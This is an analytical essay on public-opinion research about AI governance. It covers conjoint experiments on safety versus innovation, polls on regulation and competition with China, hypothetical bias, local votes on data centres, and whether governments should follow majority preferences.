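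The labels may also have favoured safety. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions people and the harm they would avoid, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions a technology but not its benefits. Lundgren and Tallberg anticipated that innovation might sound more abstract, and wrote their introductions to each subject partly for this reason. These introductions probably help, but respondents may not keep them in mind through three comparisons. A more demanding test would replace "innovation" with something like "new medicines and better-paid jobs through AI" for a random half of the sample. If respondents still chose safety about as often, the label would be unlikely to explain their preference.

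Safety and innovation can also overlap. A company might invent a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in its models, and strict standards could encourage more such research by creating a market for it. Respondents who believe this would find the choice artificial. They still have to pick a proposal, and researchers can't tell from the results which respondents hold this view and which accept the trade-off.

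### From policing and warfare to frontier AI

Lundgren and Tallberg used automated call centres and warehouses, facial recognition, and attack drones as their examples, and didn't ask about the development of frontier models. Rules for these examples would govern how employers, police forces and armies use AI. They wouldn't determine whether a company may build a more capable model, as licensing or a pause would.

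Whether the results carry over depends on how much they vary between subjects. The table shows the average effects in points.

| Preference | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.1 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Government over firms | 0.6* | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| International over national rules | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

\* Not statistically significant.

People preferred safety about as strongly for warehouses as for weapons, so they probably also prefer it for frontier AI. But the similar results could partly reflect people responding to the word "safety" without thinking much about the subject.

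The other two preferences are harder to extrapolate to frontier AI. People had no clear preference between government and firms as regulators of AI in the workplace, where Lundgren and Tallberg point out that firms are the main users. Since private companies also build frontier models, people might be similarly open to letting them regulate themselves, or they might see a frontier model as closer to a weapon and want the government in charge. Support for international rules was highest for warfare, where one country's decisions affect others most directly. A dangerous frontier model could also do harm across borders, so support for international rules may be closer to the 5 points for warfare than to the 2 points for policing or the workplace.

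These are guesses. A fourth set of comparisons, about training the most powerful AI systems, would be a better guide. Its features should include a licence and a pause, because a legislator can't tell from a preference for "safety" which of these the public would accept.

### Job losses, profits and new jobs

Experiments can also introduce a trade-off by keeping the policy question the same and changing the consequences of AI. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked how strictly governments should regulate uses of AI that displace workers, in three scenarios. In one, firms make no extra profit from the job losses. In another they do, and in the third, AI also creates new jobs.

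The article appeared in autumn 2026. Its summary dates the fieldwork to spring 2024, while the main text gives 2024 to 2025. Either way, the answers can't be a reaction to the public arguments about frontier AI in September 2026.

Support for strict regulation was highest on average when firms made no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when AI created new jobs. The effect of profits is a little unexpected, since people might have been angrier if companies got richer by dismissing workers. Respondents seem to have treated profits as some compensation for the job losses, perhaps because they expected the wider economy to benefit. They could also have seen job losses without any profit as pointless.

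Social Europe's account doesn't make clear whether each respondent saw one scenario or all three. If researchers randomly gave each person one scenario, the differences in answers are the effect of the stated consequences. If everyone answered all three, people may have adjusted their answers because they thought the change between scenarios called for it, which could overstate the effect of new jobs.

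The survey also asked about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, without mentioning any drawbacks. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. Support for strict rules was much more conditional. When AI created new jobs, the predicted level of regulation that people wanted fell below the threshold for "moderate" in every ideological group except the left, which was close to that threshold. The questions covered different policies, so the comparison is loose, but people can support an independent authority without wanting strict rules in every case.

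Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, and ideology predicted answers better than any other personal characteristic the researchers examined. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that ideology hardly mattered. One likely reason is that the studies asked about different subjects. Left and right have long disagreed about how far the state should restrain employers to protect jobs, but both can want AI to be safe. The choice of countries may also contribute, because Lundgren and Tallberg included China and India, where opinions on state ownership and equality may not line up with party politics as they do in Europe.

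People in South Korea, Denmark and Norway were less likely to want strict rules for AI at work. Social Europe suggests that generous unemployment insurance makes people more tolerant of AI that displaces workers. This could explain the results in Denmark and Norway, but the eleven countries also differ in many other ways. A researcher could test this directly by adding a scenario in which dismissed workers receive most of their former pay for two years.

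### Safety rules and the race with China

A pollster can also include a policy's possible downside in a single question. In April 2026 the American polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping their country's lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this meant potentially losing the lead. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

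This kind of question avoids the problem with conjoint averages because it counts each person once, however strongly they feel. But Swartz gives no percentage for the majority who chose stricter rules, so readers can't tell whether it was 51% or 75%. A small change in wording could reverse a narrow majority.

As the question was worded, voters would certainly get stricter rules but only "potentially" lose the lead to China. Someone who thinks the lead is safe anyway could choose stricter rules without believing they were giving anything up. Politico's question about falling behind other countries in return for safer AI has the same problem, except that a sceptical respondent might doubt the benefit instead of the loss.

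Change Research had asked a similar question in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI and slow China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters hold both priorities and choose safety when they can't have both. That fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Americans preferred safety to innovation in an experiment that didn't mention China.

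A question that describes only one level of risk can't show how much risk people would accept, though. Change Research could randomly split its sample into thirds and tell one group that stricter rules might make the United States lose its lead, another that they probably would, and the third that they certainly would. If support for the rules fell from 60% to 55% between the mildest and the strongest warning, a politician could defend strict rules even against a credible warning about China. If it fell from 60% to 35%, the rules would keep majority support only if voters doubted the warning.

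## What stated preferences can and cannot show

Most voters in Change Research's poll said they would accept stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China, but they gave up nothing by saying so. A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice with real consequences, such as a purchase or a vote.

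### The gap between saying and paying

Economists often study the difference by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. Hypothetical bias is the gap that arises because the first choice is only hypothetical. Researchers usually express it as a ratio:

hypothetical bias = stated willingness to pay / actual willingness to pay

In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, and the mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were extremely high. Ratios tended to be higher when stated amounts were larger. The paper's model predicts almost no overstatement when people say they would pay $10, but a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50.

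Other reviews give different averages. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, reports that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of only 21%.

Researchers also disagree about whether choosing between options reduces the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose than when they named an amount. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found the same. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint analysis and similar methods overstated willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. A conjoint format therefore may not protect a survey on AI from hypothetical bias.

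None of these ratios carries over directly to AI governance. If a person says they would pay $20 a month for a chatbot that independent experts have tested, a ratio between 1.35 and 2 implies they would really pay $10 to $15. But a licensing system is a public good, which everyone gets if anyone does, and Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods.

Pollsters can try to reduce respondents' tendency to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu found that three techniques help: warning respondents about this tendency, asking them how certain they are, and convincing them that their answers could have consequences. All three would add little to the cost of a survey on AI.

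### Survey choices and Swiss votes

The best evidence for trusting stated choices comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities there held referendums on individual citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, then voted in secret.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recreated these decisions in a survey. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities, randomly assigned each person to one of five survey designs, and showed them invented applicants with the same kinds of details. They then compared 21 effects in the survey, such as how much an applicant's origin changed the chance of rejection, with the same effects in the real votes.

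The table gives results for the most accurate design and for two samples whose respondents had to choose one of two applicants. The last column is the correlation between the rejection rates each survey predicted and those in the referendums.

| Survey design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
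| Two applicants side by side, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Choose one, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

Even a model fitted to the real votes reached a correlation of only 0.58, so 0.44 is a good result. In the referendums, voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than similar Dutch applicants. The best survey design reproduced this difference almost exactly, even though respondents had an obvious reason to hide such discrimination.

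Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is closest to the design in the second row, because their respondents had to choose one of two proposals. That design correctly identified the most important feature but greatly exaggerated the advantage of having lived in Switzerland for a long time. Its average error of 4 points is small next to the 12.5-point preference for safety among Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents, but larger than the respondents' 2.9-point preferences for government authority and international rules.

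The surveys were much worse at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. The best design predicted 21%, but voters rejected 37%. This suggests that surveys about AI are more reliable for finding which features of a law people care about most than for estimating how many people would support it.

Survey results can depend on who takes part. People in the university sample showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so a researcher with only their answers would have missed the main reason for rejections. Lundgren and Tallberg's panels are far more varied than the university sample, but they aren't random samples of voters either.

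The Swiss test also had unusually favourable conditions. Hainmueller and colleagues analysed only people who said they had voted in such referendums, so respondents had already made this kind of decision, and they saw nearly the same information as the actual voters had. A referendum on licensing frontier models would be new to almost everyone, and months of advertising could change people's minds before they voted.

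### Looking for a vote on AI governance

Campaigners have tried to put AI governance to a vote. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* describes proposals for the November 2026 election. One would have created a state commission with the power to register AI companies, license their systems' capabilities, refuse capability increases and impose fines. It did not make the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Proposed state ballot measures that did not appear on the ballot, 2026*. In Colorado, sponsors withdrew an AI regulation initiative before its first hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation*.

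These failures aren't evidence that voters would have rejected the proposals. A Californian initiative needs many signatures to reach the ballot, and collecting them takes money and organisation, so a popular proposal can fail before anyone votes on it.

The nearest real votes were about data centres, where companies train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Counts by other organisations differ slightly. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data centre development.

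Some coverage exaggerated the results of local votes on data centers. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes local votes in its headline as decisions by whole states, and the article itself mentions an exception in North Dakota. Many of the measures were also narrower than a ban. Several applied only to facilities above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days.

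Polls had correctly predicted the direction of these votes. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area and 14% supported them. Ballots have no "neither" option, and among people who took a side in the survey, 81% were opposed, close to the 77% in the real votes.

The close match may be partly luck. Citizens started more than half the measures, presumably in places where opposition was already strong, so these communities don't represent the country. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 restrictions, a statewide poll in October had found only 55% of adults opposed to local data centres and 57% in favour of legal limits, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

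The votes show that people will act on their stated opposition to data centres, even when the other side has far more money. The group Data Center Resistance told Capital B that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. But voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Someone can vote against a data centre next door and not object to the same company training a more powerful model elsewhere.

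Using AI doesn't reveal a preference about its governance either. Ipsos reports a "say-do gap", in which a strong majority of people say they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. This isn't inconsistent. Most people who want strict safety rules for cars also drive, and one person giving up chatbots doesn't affect whether companies test their models.

### Direction, intensity and priority

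The direction of an opinion is which side a person takes. Its intensity is how strongly they hold it, and its priority is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Most surveys on AI governance measure only direction.

Annenberg's question on data centres measured how strongly people felt as well as which side they took. In the summer survey, 44% of Americans were strongly opposed and only 5% strongly in favour. Annenberg's question on regulation showed that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but not how many of them felt strongly.

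How much voters care about an issue often matters more to a politician than which side most of them take. Suppose 70% of voters support licensing for frontier models and 30% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who sides with the majority by backing licensing would gain 1.4% of all voters and lose 3%.

In Public First's June 2026 poll of 15 countries, slightly more than a third of people named the development of AI as one of their main worries for the next five years. GZERO Media reports that this put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. To interpret the figure, readers need to know how many concerns people could choose. If the list had 15 items and everyone chose five, the average item would get a third. AI's rank among the issues is therefore more informative than the percentage.

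People can worry about AI without wanting it regulated. Respondents' fears included losing jobs and losing control of advanced systems, and these fears call for different policies.

In a nationwide poll cited by Capital B and published the day after the American midterm elections, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. This is some evidence that AI influenced the elections, but it too is a stated preference, since voters were describing their own motives. They could also have called the economy and immigration major factors. The question combined AI with data centres, so it can't separate worries about advanced models from worries about electricity bills.

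Election results are just as hard to interpret. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown attacked his opponent as "the face of data centers" and won by about 5 points. He might have won without that attack, since he had held a Senate seat before and the candidates differed on many other issues. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, which ran the October poll, warned against reading the results too simply, according to FOX 2 Detroit.

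A better test would be to ask people, before an election, to choose between invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and other issues vary at random. Researchers could then compare how much the AI position and the other positions affect people's choices.

### Whether opinions last

A government needs years to design and pass a law, so it matters whether the public will still want the law when it takes effect. Annenberg asked several questions twice in 2026, and 1,241 people took both surveys. The table gives the published 95% intervals for the changes. The correlation measures how closely people's answers in the two surveys match. A dash marks an unpublished figure.

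| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% | – | 0.56 |
| Never used or interacted with AI in the past month | 16% | 21% | – | 0.66 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | 0.64 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | – |
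| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8% | 8% | 0.1 (−2.8 to 2.9) | – |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | 0.55 |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21% | 14% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | 0.55 |

National opinion on regulation barely moved, while opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Americans can evidently change their minds quickly about an AI-related issue, perhaps especially when it involves building something near their homes. The share who hadn't used AI also rose by 5 points, so a pollster who used the spring figure as a weighting target could have been wrong by summer.

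Individual answers were less stable than the national totals. If nobody's real opinion changed between the surveys and careless or random variation was equally common in both, then:

correlation = variance of people's lasting opinions / variance of their answers

A correlation of 0.64 would mean that lasting differences between people account for 64% of the variation in their answers on AI's impact, and noise accounts for the rest. Much of that noise may come from vague answer options rather than weak opinions. The correlation was only 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, where they had to decide what counts as "a lot" or "a moderate amount".

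The same people answered the question on regulation twice, so Annenberg could easily calculate the correlation between their two answers. It didn't publish that correlation, which would be the most useful one here. A high correlation would be good evidence that the 68% hold a real opinion.

Ipsos has tracked public opinion for longer and concludes that opinion is changing more slowly than the technology. Nervousness about AI rose in every country between 2022 and 2026, but almost all the increase came in the first year, around the release of ChatGPT. In the United States, the share who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks was 37% in 2023 and 38% in 2026.

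Agreement fell elsewhere over the same three years, from 46% to 38% in Great Britain and from 42% to 37% in Germany. The question is about products, so even a flat trend wouldn't show that people's views on licensing or a pause are stable.

Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences on AI governance to change as people experience AI's effects. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents and other prominent events have moved public opinion on regulation. Their survey is therefore a weaker guide to what people will want in five years, although a serious AI accident would presumably strengthen the preference for safety.

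### The argument from preferences to policy

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that AI governance has a "triple misalignment". The major powers have chosen conflicting models, several of these models differ from what the public wants, and short-term incentives to innovate conflict with the public's long-term concern about risk. They conclude that governments that want lasting support may need to emphasize safety more, strengthen public oversight and invest in international coordination.

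The core of the argument has four steps:

1. Citizens prefer rules that put safety first, come from governments and apply internationally.
2. The approaches of leading AI powers lack some or all of these features.
3. Rules that match citizens' preferences win more trust and compliance, and last longer.
4. Governments should therefore move towards what citizens prefer.

The evidence for what citizens prefer is much stronger on safety than on the other two features. Lundgren and Tallberg mainly compare each power's approach with the average preferences of citizens across seven countries, but governments normally answer to their own people. The table therefore compares each power's approach with the preferences of its own citizens, using Germans as a proxy for the EU public.

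| Approach, as Lundgren and Tallberg describe it | What people there preferred |
|---|---|
| EU: safety, public authority, international cooperation | Safety, government, international rules |
| US: innovation, market-led governance, national flexibility | Safety, government by a small margin, no clear preference between national and international rules |
| China: innovation with state-led risk management, central control | No clear preference between safety and innovation, government, national rules |

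Only the American approach clearly differs from what its own public wants, and the difference is mainly on safety. China's approach differs from the seven-country average but is close to what Chinese respondents chose, assuming they answered candidly.

### Reducing a country's policy to three features

To compare policies with preferences, Lundgren and Tallberg have to assign each policy to a combination of their three features. They hadn't included this comparison in the plan they registered before the survey, and they label it exploratory.

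The assignments can change the result a lot. The experiment's average effects give a package of innovation, government authority and national rules about a 44% chance of being chosen. If we classify China's approach as safety-oriented because of its risk controls, the figure rises to 56%. China then moves from near the bottom of the eight packages to near the top without any change in Chinese policy or public opinion.

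The categories also combine very different rules. Lundgren and Tallberg place both the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI Principles in the most popular category, although only the AI Act is legally binding. They describe the American approach as relying heavily on self-regulation, which fits federal policy better than the country as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state governments have been at the forefront of debates on deepfakes and whistleblower protections.

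Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking people in each country whether they want specific rules, such as a required safety test before release, and then checking whether the country's law already contains them. This takes much less judgement than deciding whether a whole country favours "innovation".

### Preferences and compliance

Lundgren and Tallberg didn't measure compliance, so the claim that popular rules work better depends on earlier research. They cite six works on subjects such as international law, global institutions and Swiss energy policy, and none of them mentions AI in its title.

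Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* argues that people obey authorities they consider fair, even when they dislike a particular decision. If this holds for AI, a government could gain more legitimacy by consulting people openly and explaining its choices than by adopting the most popular policy package from a survey.

Rules on training frontier models also differ from speed limits in who has to comply. Millions of people decide every day whether to obey a speed limit, so public support directly affects whether it works. A rule on training frontier models applies to a handful of companies. Public opinion can still influence them, for example by making politicians more willing to fund inspections, but their compliance may depend more on the size of the fines and the chance of being caught than on the rule's popularity.

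The claim that unpopular policies are less likely to last has better support. The data centre votes are an example of the public resistance that Lundgren and Tallberg warn about. The National Law Review points out that measures adopted by voters can also be harder to undo than ordinary local rules. But many unpopular policies survive because few people care enough to change their vote over them, so how long a policy lasts probably depends on how much the issue matters to voters as well as whether they support the policy.

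### Whether a majority should decide

Even if popular rules worked better, that wouldn't mean governments should always adopt them. Some questions about frontier AI are technical. For example, most people can't judge whether a particular test would reveal that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so a survey on that question would mostly record guesses.

Other decisions affect people in more than one country. If a majority of Americans wanted fewer safety rules and got them, people in Canada and Kenya would share the risk without having had a say. Averaging across countries doesn't solve this, because the result can depend on whether each country or each person counts equally. And if Germans want international rules while Chinese people prefer national ones, a survey can't settle whose preference should prevail.

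Defenders of majority rule can reply that the most important choices aren't purely technical. An expert can estimate how much a safety test would reduce the risk of an accident and how long it would delay a new medicine. But whether the delay is worth it is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority. Many countries already regulate medicines this way, with elected politicians deciding that drugs must be safe and effective and specialists deciding how to test them.

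If governments ignored the public, companies with a financial interest in AI would still lobby and officials would still bring their own preferences, so the decision wouldn't be left to neutral experts. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety is weaker among well-educated, well-paid professionals. Most senior officials and executives belong to this group, so leaving the choice to them could produce policies that differ from what most people want.

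The reply is weaker for questions that cross borders, but it still partly holds. People in Canada and Kenya would gain little if Americans had no say either. Their best protection is an agreement between governments, and each government has more reason to sign one if its own voters want it.

This reply justifies giving public opinion a lot of weight, but not treating a survey as a vote, because elections and referendums, unlike surveys, give opponents time to make their case and leave someone accountable for the result. A reasonable middle position is that a government should explain itself publicly when it goes against a large and lasting majority. When proposals differed on the goal, Americans chose safety over innovation about 65% of the time. If repeated surveys confirm that preference, a government that puts innovation first should explain why. Americans were almost evenly divided on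 international rules, so the government can choose either side without going against a large majority.
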